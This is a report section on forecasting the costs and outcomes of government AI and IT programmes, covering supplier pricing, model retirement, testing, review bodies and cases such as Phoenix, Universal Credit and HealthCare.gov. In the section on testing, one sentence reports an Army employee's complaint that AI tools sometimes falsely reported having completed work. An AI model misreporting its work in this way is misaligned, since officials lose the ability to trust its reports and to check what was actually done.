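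Cheap introductory offers can give suppliers the same kind of leverage. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies their AI for $1, and Google charged 47 cents (Token Runner, *A Dollar a Year*, 2026). *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares these deals with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government earlier in the decade, and warns that such offers aren't really free. In September 2026 OpenAI switched from a flat fee to charges based on use, and other companies' deals were close to expiring (Robles, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, 2026). The General Services Administration says the cheap deals saved $1.4 billion, but that figure is unaudited and based on list prices, which many agencies might never have paid.

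Forecasters should use the commercial price as the baseline from the start, because an introductory price is useless for this purpose. If an agency pays $1 in the first year and $1 million in the second, its cost has risen a millionfold, but that increase doesn't measure how well the project was managed. Nobody yet knows how much extra suppliers can charge once agencies depend on them, because most agencies are only now leaving the introductory deals.

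Suppliers can also lose the right to provide a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An agency can usually keep running conventional software on its own servers after the supplier stops selling it, but it loses access to a model hosted on the supplier's computers as soon as the supplier withdraws it.

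The interruption lasted 19 days, and an agency with a tested alternative could have switched to it. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it seems reasonable to lower the chance of a year without a long interruption by two to five percentage points for a service that relies on a single hosted model and has no tested alternative. The risk may be higher outside the United States. The British committee warned that dependence on a few American suppliers leaves the government's digital plans exposed to decisions made abroad.

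### Models that change during the programme

Developers replace AI models much faster than governments replace IT systems. Zhang and colleagues found that developers announced a model version's retirement a median of 11 months after release and stopped serving it after 16. If an agency spends a year on procurement and two years on the build, the version it chose at the start will probably be withdrawn before launch. A service that runs for five years would then need at least three more changes of model.

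For a government department, the release of a newer model matters less than losing access to the old one. The most advanced versions lost half of their share of marketplace revenue within 12 weeks, but an old model still answers questions as well as it did when it was released. Buyers on this marketplace are also unusually free to switch, and about half of the categorised use is programming. In translation, the leading models' share didn't decline. So a department that translates letters with last year's model may have little reason to change until the developer withdraws it. The department then has to repeat its tests, and its plan should include time and money for them.

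The replacement will usually be better, which is a reason for a more favourable forecast. But higher benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability ranking, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Better models should therefore help most with narrow tasks, such as answering questions from an agency's public web pages. If a trial from 2025 or earlier suggests a 40% chance that a chatbot will be accurate enough to open, doubling the odds to account for better models raises the chance to 57%. The doubling is a judgement, and it applies only if the team can change models and test again, which it can't do if the contract fixes the model version at the start.

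### Cheaper code and the same old data

AI could make it much cheaper to replace a legacy system, because it can now write and convert a great deal of software. The evaluation group METR tracks this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update of November 2026 added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is still fast. Engineers who convert old code can check the model's work by feeding the same cases into the old and new systems, comparing the payments and rejecting any version that gets them wrong.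 If nobody could spot the failures, a 50% success rate would be dangerous in a payment system.

Models do less well on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked them to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Replacing a benefits system involves many such judgements. If a rule in the old system has underpaid widowers for 20 years, a new system that copies it exactly will keep underpaying them. Somebody has to notice the rule, find out whether the law requires it and decide what to do.

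Code is also only part of a programme's cost. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the contract for the record system made up 42% of the money committed by early 2025, and that contract covered more than programming. Suppose writing and converting code accounts for 30% of a programme's cost and AI makes it two-thirds cheaper. The whole programme then costs 20% less, and even free code would save only 30%. No government seems to have published a cost comparison from a completed replacement of a core system, which would show the real saving.

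If officials made their estimate without assuming any help from AI, a forecaster could take up to 20% off the build cost. If they already assumed a saving of that size, the forecast cost ratio should stay the same. If they assumed a saving of 50%, the forecaster should expect a larger overrun than the reference class suggests.

Forecasters usually don't need to adjust for poor data and old systems, although people often cite them as reasons why government AI will disappoint. The British committee found serious deficiencies in how public bodies manage their data, but earlier projects had the same problems, so the record of legacy replacements already reflects them. An exception is an office assistant that would normally be compared with ordinary office software but starts to search an agency's case files. The forecaster should then compare it with projects that had to connect to old records.

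### Errors that are hard to test for

A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, so testers can repeat a failure and trace its cause. A language model can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and a small change in the question can change the answer. Weisberger reports one Army employee's complaint that the AI tools occasionally produced false reports of having completed work.

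Testers therefore have to estimate the error rate from a sample, which takes many checks when serious errors are rare. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service that gives a million answers a year, that would be 10,000 serious errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 answers without finding a serious error. They would have to repeat much of this checking if the model changed.

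Perfection is the wrong standard for an AI system, because officials make mistakes too, as the audit of Canada's tax agency showed. A team can save a lot of time by agreeing on an acceptable error rate before the tests.

A schedule copied from an ordinary IT project will probably leave too little time for such tests. If the plan doesn't include them, it seems reasonable to cut the odds of launching on time by a third. That would lower McKinsey's figure for public IT projects finishing on time from 47% to about 37%. For systems that decide cases, hidden errors are one more reason to keep the range for serious harm from older systems.

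### Capability forecasts and delivery forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, while governments have often overestimated what their IT projects would deliver. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

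The errors varied in size. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also fairly close, though one for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's evidence is partly a review of his own forecasts. But the errors in both sources were mostly underestimates, so it would be unwise for a government forecast to assume that AI will stay at its present level.

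Both records can be right because a programme needs more than a capable model. A model passes a benchmark once it answers the questions, but a government programme also needs usable data, connections to other systems, staff who use the tool and managers who change the work. Todd's forecasts fit this explanation. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

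Consider an invented programme to process benefit claims with AI. Each probability assumes that the programme has met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Earlier forecast | After a big rise in capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task well enough | 50% | 95% |
| The agency can give it usable data | 60% | 60% |
| Staff use it regularly | 80% | 80% |
| Managers turn the time saved into lower costs | 50% | 50% |
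| All four | 12% | 23% |

The rise in capability nearly doubles the chance of success, so ignoring it would be a serious mistake. But even with a perfect model, the chance would be only 24%.

The main objection to this calculation is that better AI could improve the other rows too, by cleaning the data, building the connections and becoming so easy to use that nearly everyone uses it. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to think AI programmes will eventually do better than the IT record suggests. But however capable the model, an agency still needs legal permission to share tax records, and a minister still has to decide to close offices. If agencies completed core replacements for much less than similar earlier ones cost, that would be good evidence that the other constraints are easing. Until that happens, a forecaster should raise the first row when models improve and change the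 others only on evidence from government programmes.

### Adjustments for the four kinds of AI

Several of these adjustments overlap, and a forecaster who applies all of them can return to an inside view. Without measured evidence for a larger change, the combined adjustments should at most double or halve the odds of any outcome. In the table, "measured" means the figure comes from published data on AI services, although applying it to a particular agency still takes judgement. "Judged" means the direction follows from the mechanism but the size is an informed guess.

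| Kind of AI | Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed assistants for staff | Use the commercial price as the baseline, even if the first year is nearly free | Measured |
| Licensed assistants for staff | Lower the price per token by 7% a year for the same model, or about 40% if the agency keeps switching to newer ones, unless the estimate already does so | Measured |
| Licensed assistants for staff | Halve the odds of a cost ratio above 2 if there is an enforceable spending cap; double them if charges depend on use and there is no cap | Judged |
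| Chatbots for the public | Double the odds of sufficient accuracy implied by trials from 2025 or earlier, if the team can change models and retest | Judged |
| Chatbots for the public | Cut the odds of opening on time by a third if the plan leaves out large-sample testing | Judged |
| Systems that score or decide cases | Keep the range for serious harm from older automated systems; use its upper half if nobody can explain the results | Judged |
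| AI built into core systems | Take up to 20% off the build cost if the estimate assumes no help from AI; otherwise make no reduction | Judged |
| AI built into core systems | Allow for a change of model about every 16 months | Measured |
| AI built into core systems | Cut the odds of finishing on time by a third if the plan leaves out testing or changes of model | Judged |
| All four, if they rely on one hosted model | Take two to five percentage points off the chance of a year without a long interruption, unless there is a tested alternative | Judged |

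## Independent review with the power to stop a project

Outside reviewers have stopped some bad government IT projects, but nobody has shown how often review prevents failure. Governments usually send their largest and riskiest projects to reviewers, so a poor record among reviewed projects is weak evidence that review does not work. And if a project stops early, no one can know how it would have ended.

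### Who reviews, and who has to listen

Governments have tried many kinds of review since 2000. They differ most in whether the reviewer can refuse funding or can only advise the people running the project.

| Scheme | Who reviews, and when | Can the reviewer stop a project? | Is the advice public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK gateway reviews, from 2001 | Small teams from outside the project, at set stages from business case to benefits | No | Not routinely |
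| UK Major Projects Authority, from 2011, and its successors | Central reviewers, before key approvals or when a project is in trouble | Not alone, but the Treasury can withhold approval | Yearly delivery ratings |
| UK spending controls on technology, from 2010 | Cabinet Office staff, before a department commits money | Yes | In part |
| Dutch BIT, from 2015, now called AcICT | A separate review body, usually before the main work starts | No, the minister decides | Yes, and parliament gets the minister's reply |
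| Norwegian external quality assurance, from 2000 | Consultants under contract to the finance ministry, before parliament votes the money and, since 2005, also when the government chooses a solution | No, the cabinet and parliament decide | Yes |
| Danish IT council, from 2011 | Experienced managers from public bodies and companies, before the project starts | No | Regular status reports |
| US TechStat sessions, from 2010 | The White House budget office and the agency's leaders, usually when a project is in trouble | Yes, with the agency | In part |
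| US procurement reform law (FITARA), from 2014 | The agency's own chief information officer, before it signs IT contracts | Yes, but the reviewer is an insider | Not routinely |

Reviewers without the power to stop a project can change very little. The NHS's national IT programme went through about 30 gateway reviews. The government kept them confidential until 2009, by which time two of the four main suppliers had left.

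Reviewers with more backing have changed the course of some projects. In early 2013 the Major Projects Authority was so worried about Universal Credit that its head ran the programme himself for about three months. The Department for Work and Pensions later wrote off at least £34 million of software and changed its plan. Universal Credit eventually worked, but it might have recovered without the intervention.

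The Dutch review body BIT had a clearer effect on a project to modernise the national population register. The minister ended the project in 2017 after a critical BIT report, with about €100 million already spent. The advice wasn't binding, but members of parliament could read it, which made it harder for the minister to ignore. The project had been running for years when BIT opened, so this case can't show how much an early review would have saved.

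### Savings that nobody can check

The British spending controls came closest to a real veto. Departments needed Cabinet Office approval for large technology purchases and for much smaller digital projects. The Government Digital Service estimated that the controls helped departments spend about £1.3 billion less over the five years to April 2016. Internal auditors checked the government's savings claims in those years, but they couldn't observe what departments would have spent without the controls. For example, if a department wants £10 million, asks for £12 million because it expects a cut, and gets £10 million, the controls appear to have saved £2 million.

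Lower spending also doesn't mean that projects delivered more. The controls began at the same time as deep budget cuts, new rules for suppliers and the hiring of in-house engineers, so even a real improvement in delivery would be hard to attribute to review alone.

The American claims are weaker still. The White House budget office said in 2011 that TechStat sessions had saved almost $4 billion over the lifetimes of the projects. GAO couldn't validate the results in 2013 because the budget office didn't supply evidence that it had checked them. GAO also found that the budget office's own sessions covered fewer than one in five of the government's medium- and high-risk IT investments.

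### The evidence from Norway

Norway's scheme has the best record of these, though mostly from roads, railways and buildings. The consultants produce a *stochastic estimate*, which gives a range of possible costs with a probability for each. Parliament then usually approves a budget close to the P85, the amount that the project is estimated to have an 85% chance of staying within. The agency running the project can't spend all of it without permission. About four in five completed projects have stayed within the approved budget, which is close to the 85% expected if the estimates are well calibrated.

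Morten Welde and Ole Jonny Klakegg, two Norwegian researchers, argued in 2022 that stochastic estimates and external review together help avoid overruns. This is plausible, but the two are usually used together, so it is hard to tell how much external review adds. A P85 budget also includes a generous reserve, and an agency that asked for the same sum without review might stay within it just as often.

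Park's study of British transport projects has a similar weakness, because the rule it examined also raised the projects' budgets. There seems to be no study that compares reviewed government IT projects with similar ones that were not reviewed.

### How stopping projects changes the figures

Review can improve the record of finished projects by stopping bad ones, even if it makes no project better. Suppose a government approves 100 IT projects, and 14 of them would cost at least twice their estimates, the share McKinsey found for public projects. If a reviewer stops 20 projects, including ten of those 14, only four of the 80 that finish, or 5%, overrun that badly.

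But the reviewer has also stopped ten projects that would have stayed under twice their estimates. Review therefore reduces the number of projects that finish within that limit from 86 of the 100 to 76. The government may still be better off, because the ten extreme overruns could have cost more than the ten lost projects were worth. A forecaster judging whether a newly approved programme will deliver should lower the chance of an extreme overrun and raise the chance of cancellation.

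A better study is possible because several governments review only projects above a set cost. The threshold is €5 million in the Netherlands and NOK 300 million for digital projects in Norway. Researchers could compare projects just above the threshold with those just below it, which should be alike in most other ways. They would have to check whether agencies had split projects or lowered estimates to stay below the threshold.

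Until somebody does this, any adjustment for review is a judgement. It seems reasonable to cut the odds of a cost ratio above 2 by up to a third if the reviewer can withhold money, sees the project before the main contract is signed and has stopped projects before. Cutting the odds by a third lowers a 14% chance to about 10%. No cut is justified if the review is purely advisory. The same is true if the projects in the reference class went through the same scheme, because the base rate then already includes the effect of the review.

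### Vermont's paused overhaul

The US state of Vermont is trying to replace five old personnel and finance systems with one commercial product, Workday. The work has effectively been paused since April 2026, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Vermont’s $80M IT overhaul pause lengthens as ‘shocking’ audit finds more concerns*. In November auditors called progress "unsatisfactory" and found that the state still couldn't answer crucial questions about cost, timing and how Workday would replace or connect to the old software. The governor's administration is taking six more months to prepare, and the cost estimate has risen from about $70 million to $80 million.

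Vermont signed a ten-year, $28.9 million contract with Workday in 2022, before anyone had done a full review. It had not yet chosen a company to install the software, as the legislature's IT consultant explained in a memo (Gauvin (2024), in *Status of ERP Project Review and Project Background*). Eight states were already using Workday when Vermont set aside money for the finance part, but none had adopted that part across its whole government. Iowa had planned to, but cancelled in 2023 because the product wouldn't meet some of its needs.

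The consultant could advise stopping the project but could not order it. A committee of six legislators had to approve the release of $11.8 million, nearly half of the $24.6 million the legislature had set aside. The administration could stop the project at any time, but it was also the project's sponsor.

The consultant warned in November 2024, early enough to be useful, that the state had never done a *gap analysis*, a comparison of what its old systems do with what Workday can do (Gauvin, 2024). Without one, nobody could know the full cost. Wrenner (2025), a member of the committee, complained that an independent review had reached the legislators only days before their meeting that month. The committee seems to have released the money, since the installation contract that depended on its approval went ahead.

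Officials rejected the criticism. VTDigger (2025) reported that Denise Reilly-Hughes, who runs the state's digital agency, said the agency had done "multiple gap analyses". In October 2025 Reilly-Hughes (2025) added that the project team kept a workbook of gaps and planned fixes. But by January 2026 the state's own project office rated the project red (Gauvin, 2026), and in April the consultant told legislators that all three main concerns from 2024 remained unresolved (Gauvin, 2026, *ERP Project Update*). One contractor was still working out the requirements while another installed Workday as if they were settled.

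The administration itself decided to pause the project, about 17 months after the 2024 warning. It had planned to launch the personnel and finance parts separately, but found that they depended on each other too much. VTDigger reported that this change of plan followed feedback from employees working on the system. The November audit then helped to extend the pause. Vermont is therefore better evidence that reviewers can spot a problem early than that they can stop a project.

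Nobody has published a separate cost for the delay. The $10 million increase isn't a good measure, because the change of plan may account for some of it. The Workday contract gives a rough idea of part of the cost, since Vermont pays an average of $2.9 million a year whether or not it uses all the software. The state had paid $2.35 million before the installation began. It must also keep its old systems running longer.

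Continuing the project could have cost far more. It is still unclear whether Workday can replace the finance systems of the labour and transport departments, and an earlier independent review put the cost of replacing them separately at $25–35 million each. If the $80 million doesn't include that work, the total could reach $130–150 million. A hasty launch could also have hurt state employees. In 2023, Oregon paid thousands of its employees incorrectly after mishandling its move to Workday, and Rhode Island's governor dismissed a senior official after similar problems.

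By April 2026 Vermont had approved invoices for about $12 million of a $36.2 million installation budget, so about two thirds of the money was still unspent when the project was paused. The pause will be worthwhile if the state uses it to establish what Workday can and can't do.

### AI that never reaches a reviewer

Much government AI probably escapes this kind of review because it costs too little to trigger it. For example, a one-year licence for 10,000 staff at €30 a month each costs €3.6 million, which is below the Dutch threshold of €5 million. If the agency renews the licence every year, the total passes the threshold during the second year, even though nobody decided to start a large project. The introductory deals that gave American agencies a chatbot for $1 would fall below any threshold based on price.

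A cost threshold is also a poor way to find the systems most likely to harm people. Robodebt was cheap to set up and technically simple. To catch similar systems, a government would do better to review every system that can cut a benefit or demand a payment, however little the system costs.

Agencies can also get AI without setting out to buy it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four federal agencies. In one, the General Services Administration bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment. The supplier added a customer service chatbot that the agency hadn't specified, so a review before the purchase couldn't have covered it.

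Other agencies deliberately use contracts they already have. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so they used an existing one, and then couldn't require the supplier to test the system after the award. Agencies have good reason to hurry. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a new contract can take two years to award, and approval alone up to a year. Developers also retire models quickly, so a slow review may approve one that the agency will soon have to replace.

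In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, under a special authority that is mostly exempt from the usual procurement rules. Such agreements can attract companies that don't normally work for the government, but GAO had previously found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

US federal guidance requires an official to authorise an AI system before an agency puts it into operation, and encourages agencies to test systems before signing a contract. Buyers can also refuse a bad offer without an outside reviewer. The Army, for example, turned down a proposal to charge about $300,000 a year in AI licence fees for each of its new combat vehicles, which would have totalled more than $500 million a year.

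GAO's 13 cases show how AI can go unreviewed, but not how often this happens. Older evidence suggests that gaps are common even where a law requires approval. In January 2018 GAO reported that 22 agencies applying the 2014 procurement law had identified IT contracts worth $14.7 billion in one year but missed another $4.5 billion, almost a quarter of the total. Chief information officers had properly reviewed only 11 of the 96 contracts that GAO picked at random at ten agencies.

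A forecaster should ask which reviewer has examined the AI part of a programme. A review of the original software contract doesn't cover AI that the supplier added later.

### The Pentagon's oversight office

At the US Department of Defense, oversight of AI depends more on coordination than on the power to stop a project. GAO explains in its October 2026 audit that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets policy for responsible AI, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The officer reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved the post under the official in charge of research and engineering. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritises speed and sets new timelines for AI development.

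The oversight office is short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Its main coordinating council didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026). Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that, while the council wasn't meeting, they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with.

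The department is also behind on its 2022 plan to put its principles for responsible AI into practice. By April 2026 it had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks, or 55%, against a target of 76% by the end of the 2025 financial year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Finishing the rest wouldn't prove that the AI is safe, because the office tracks completed tasks and has no measure of whether its principles are working.

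GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had set up an oversight body or started to. But four of the ten said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, EconoTimes reported, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Ten cases can't represent the 378 uses the department had counted, and officials believe the true number is higher.

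GAO can't order the Pentagon to change anything either. The department agreed to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The charter seems much more likely to come soon than the new staff, because officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

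## Small releases, in-house engineers and contracts

How officials organise the daily work affects a project's outcome more than outside reviews do, because reviewers see the project only now and then. Engineers and auditors often credit five arrangements with success: releasing a system to a few users first, splitting it into parts that engineers can replace separately, employing engineers who can judge suppliers, keeping the same senior official in charge, and paying suppliers only for parts that work. Most of the evidence comes from programmes that recovered after adopting several of these at once, so it supports the combination better than any single arrangement.

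### How the arrangements should work

Suppose a pensions agency is replacing its payment system. It could first pay 500 pensioners through the new system and leave everyone else on the old one. If 5% of the payments are wrong, staff have 25 to correct. If the agency had moved five million pensioners on one day, the same fault would have produced 250,000 wrong payments. Officials also learn from an early release how long the work really takes, while they can still change the plan.

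Splitting the system also limits the damage by making its parts easier to replace. If the part that calculates pensions and the part that writes letters exchange data only through a fixed, documented connection, engineers can rewrite one without touching the other. This reduces the dependencies that may explain why a few IT projects overrun so badly. The agency can also buy the parts from different suppliers and drop a supplier that does poor work.

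An agency needs its own engineers to recognise poor work. They can read the supplier's code and run their own tests instead of relying on a demonstration. If the senior owner, the official who answers for the whole programme, stays until the benefits are due, they have less reason to meet the launch date by making cuts that will cause trouble later.

The contract should make it easy to act on what the engineers find. An agency can pay for each part once it passes the agency's tests, or hire a supplier's team for a few months at a time and renew only if the team keeps producing working software. A single large contract is harder to leave, and it requires the agency to describe everything it wants years before anyone uses the system.

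### HealthCare.gov before and after its rescue

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 to people in 36 states. Only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which audits the US health department, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors to find out why.

The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, but nobody was responsible for coordinating their work. Seven people held one director's post in about five years. CMS named a single project lead in August 2013 without telling the whole team. Until two months before the launch, only 51 of its technical staff were working on the site. CMS never completed a test of the whole system. The main contract paid the supplier's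 costs plus a fixed fee, so CMS also had to pay for fixing the supplier's defects.

Three weeks after the launch, the health department appointed a new leader, and a small group of engineers from technology companies joined the repair. They worked alongside CMS staff and the existing contractors, and people took on tasks according to skill, regardless of employer. The team had often learned of failures from CNN, so it bought tools to monitor the site. It repaired the existing code instead of starting again. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month.

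CMS dropped about half of the features on its list for the second year. It tried a new application form on a small group of customers before the main enrolment period and held back a new login system that wasn't ready. The site could then support 250,000 simultaneous users, as many as had arrived on the day it first opened, and it had no outages.

This is a good comparison because the agency, the law and many of the contractors stayed the same. But few programmes get a president's attention, volunteers from leading technology firms and staff willing to work 24-hour shifts. The rescue was also expensive. CMS's estimate for the six main contracts rose 78%, from $464 million to $824 million, although some of the increase paid for new requirements.

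### Universal Credit before and after its reset

In 2010 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions planned to move eight million households from six older benefits to Universal Credit by 2017. It reset the programme in 2013, after the central reviewers stepped in. The department kept its first system for simpler claims while a team that included its own engineers built a second, digital one. It tried the digital system in part of one London borough in late 2014 and, according to ITPro's *Universal Credit backup plan "non-existent", warns watchdog*, planned to expand it from May 2016. The National Audit Office judged that the reset had put the programme on a sounder basis "but at significant cost".

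The new system was open to new claims across the whole country from 2018 and faced its hardest test in 2020. The department received 2.4 million new claims between 1 March and 26 May that year, compared with 2.9 million people already receiving the benefit in February. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), the department paid people promptly, but it suspended some checks to do so, and fraud and error increased.

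The reset produced a working service, but it was late and over budget. The estimated cost rose from £2.0 billion in the 2018 business case to £2.9 billion in December 2023, an increase of 45%. New anti-fraud measures account for £415 million of the increase, which would otherwise be about 25%. By early 2024 the completion date had moved to 2028, largely because ministers, to save money, had delayed moving one group of claimants. They later brought that group's move forward and aimed to finish in early 2026, more than eight years after the original date.

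Small tests helped with the last stage, but officials didn't act on everything they learned. In 2022 the department ran a trial with 1,848 claimants to test its process for moving people off the old benefits. It then sent out 99.9% of the planned notices in the first nine months of the national rollout. But in 21% of the cases it had closed, the household never claimed Universal Credit and lost its old benefit, compared with the 3% the department had assumed. The trial had shown lower take-up among people on tax credits, but the department didn't raise its assumption until seven months into the rollout.

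Leadership also became more stable. The National Audit Office found that the department was still struggling to settle its senior roles in 2014, but Neil Couling became the senior owner that year and stayed for about a decade. His long tenure can't be given sole credit, because much else changed at the same time.

### Phoenix, the pay system that lost its pilot

Canada's government did the opposite with Phoenix, a system to pay 290,000 public employees. In 2012 IBM, the main supplier, said that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the executives in charge didn't ask for more money. Instead, they removed or postponed more than 100 functions, assigned fewer people to the project and cut the gap between the two launch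 waves from seven months to two.

They had also planned a pilot in one department. In June 2015 they cancelled it because the system had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. The defects should have been a reason to delay, since a pilot is meant to find such problems. Auditors later checked 111 of the functions planned for the launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the others had failed their tests, and nobody had tested them again.

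Phoenix went live in early 2016. By then the government had replaced about 1,200 pay adviser posts with 550 posts at a new pay centre, so fewer experienced people could correct mistakes. In one pay run in April 2017, about half of employees had an error in their pay.

The cost test leaves out most of what the government has spent on Phoenix. The project has a cost ratio of 1.0 because the government initially spent C$309 million, as Duggan (2025) reported, against a budget of C$310 million for the whole pay reform. But fixing the pay problems has cost more than C$5 billion, a senior official said in CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025). The reform was supposed to save C$70 million a year, so covering the repairs would take about 70 years of those savings. The bill is still growing, with C$937.5 million spent on Phoenix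 in 2024–25, including some ordinary payroll work, according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)*.

The missing pilot was only one cause. Arianne Reza, the top official at the pay department, told MPs that the government had underestimated how hard it would be to change the software and centralise the pay staff at the same time (Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026)). A pilot in one department might not have shown how the new pay centre would cope with dozens, but it would have revealed many of the missing functions.

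Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a commercial product, Dayforce, at an estimated cost of C$4.2 billion or more. The estimate leaves out important costs of moving departments to the new system, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). Officials rejected switching all employees at once. Three organisations are due to switch first, in 2027–28, and both systems will run until everyone has moved.

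The old pressures remain, however. In January 2026 the department cut about three years from the schedule, partly to avoid paying to run two systems for so long. All departments are now due to move by March 2031, according to Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds*. In March 2026 the pay centre still had 132,000 transactions past its service standard, and any it doesn't clear could carry errors into Dayforce.

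### Estonia's data exchange

Estonian government agencies have shared data since 2001 through a network called X-Road. Each agency keeps its own records. When a benefits office needs someone's address, its system sends a request to the population register through a standard gateway, which checks who sent it, encrypts the message and keeps a signed log. An agency can replace its database without the others having to change theirs, as long as it still answers requests in the agreed form.

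X-Road has lasted 25 years, and Finland has adopted the same technology. This is good evidence that independent systems can work together for a long time if they share strict rules for exchanging data. It is weaker evidence about what a large country with many legacy systems could achieve, for the same reasons as with Estonia's health records. The popular claim that X-Road saves Estonians hundreds of years of working time annually is based on an assumed number of minutes saved per request, not on measured savings.

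### Evidence from larger samples

In a 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared modular projects, which are built from standard repeated units, with all others. They counted solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular.

| | Modular projects | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 612 | 10,399 |
| Average cost overrun | 12% | 54% |
| Share more than 50% over budget | 8.3% | 18.7% |
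| Tail exponent | 2.63 | 0.97 |

The exponents differ enough that, in the fitted curves, doubling the cost ratio cuts the probability of exceeding it to about a sixth for modular projects but only to about half for the others.

This is weak evidence on whether splitting up an IT system helps. All 5,360 IT projects are in the "other" group, and they account for much of the gap. Without them, that group's average overrun falls to about 33%. Modular projects may also be simpler. A solar farm has no old records to move and no staff who must change how they work, so it might stay near its budget even if its panels weren't standard units.

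Another objection to the grouping is that Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose it after noticing that the four types they class as modular had the lowest average overruns in their table. Roads, which they put in the other group, have almost the same average overrun as pipelines, which they count as modular (15% against 14%). They acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, and they ask other researchers to repeat the test with new data.

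American federal data cover software directly, but they mostly describe plans. The White House budget office wants projects to deliver something usable every six months. In 2014 GAO found that almost three quarters of the 89 investments it examined had no plans to do so. In its 2016 review, agencies reported such plans for 64% of 469 active projects. These counts don't show whether the projects kept to their plans or overran less.

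In a survey of Norwegian software projects that Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen published in 2005, projects developed in flexible stages overran less than those that followed one fixed sequence, even though the projects were similar in size and delivered a similar share of the planned functions. The survey was small, and managers may have chosen the flexible approach when they already had a cooperative customer. The results support a modest benefit from flexible development, but not one as large as the difference between a 12% and a 54% overrun.

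### Joins, deadlines and divided responsibility

Splitting a system into parts creates connections that somebody has to manage. A system of five parts has ten pairs that might need to exchange data, and a system of 20 has 190. HealthCare.gov failed first at one of these connections. The company that built the login system allowed for too little traffic because it believed that visitors could look at plans without an account, when in fact everyone had to log in. CMS later hired the same company to coordinate the others, which by all accounts helped.

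Dividing the work can also leave nobody in charge of the whole. Britain is moving departments' finance and personnel systems into five shared groups, each with its own senior owner. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing in May 2026, an MP asked who was in overall charge and who would be fired if the programme failed. Jerome Glass, who led the overall strategy, had been in post for about a month. He replied that each group had someone in charge, and that a single huge project would have been more likely to run into trouble. He may well be right, but the five groups still depend on decisions that none of their owners can make alone.

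Some changes can't start small. If parliament changes a tax rate from 6 April, the tax office has to apply it to everyone from that day. It can still run the new calculation alongside the old one for months beforehand and compare the results without sending bills. Officials should also check whether a deadline is real. Some people working on HealthCare.gov thought the law fixed the launch date of 1 October, but it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January.

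Phasing can also leave users worse off while they wait. When British ministers delayed moving the last large group to Universal Credit, about half of that group would have been better off on the new benefit, by around £130 a month on average. Starting small also doesn't help when the policy itself is at fault. Robodebt's method of averaging income was already unlawful when the scheme was a pilot, and it was then applied to 400,000 more people.

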